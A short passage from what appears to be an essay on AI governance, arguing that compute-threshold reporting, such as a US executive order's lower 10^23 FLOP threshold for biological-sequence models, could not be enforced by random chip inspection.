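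The reply is weakest for specialised models, because training a model for one field often takes much less computing than training a general one. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 reflected this difference. According to Rahman, it required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Catching a run of 10²³ FLOP among ten million chips would take over seven million inspections a year. Random inspection could not enforce a threshold that low, so governments would need another way to find dangerous biological models.
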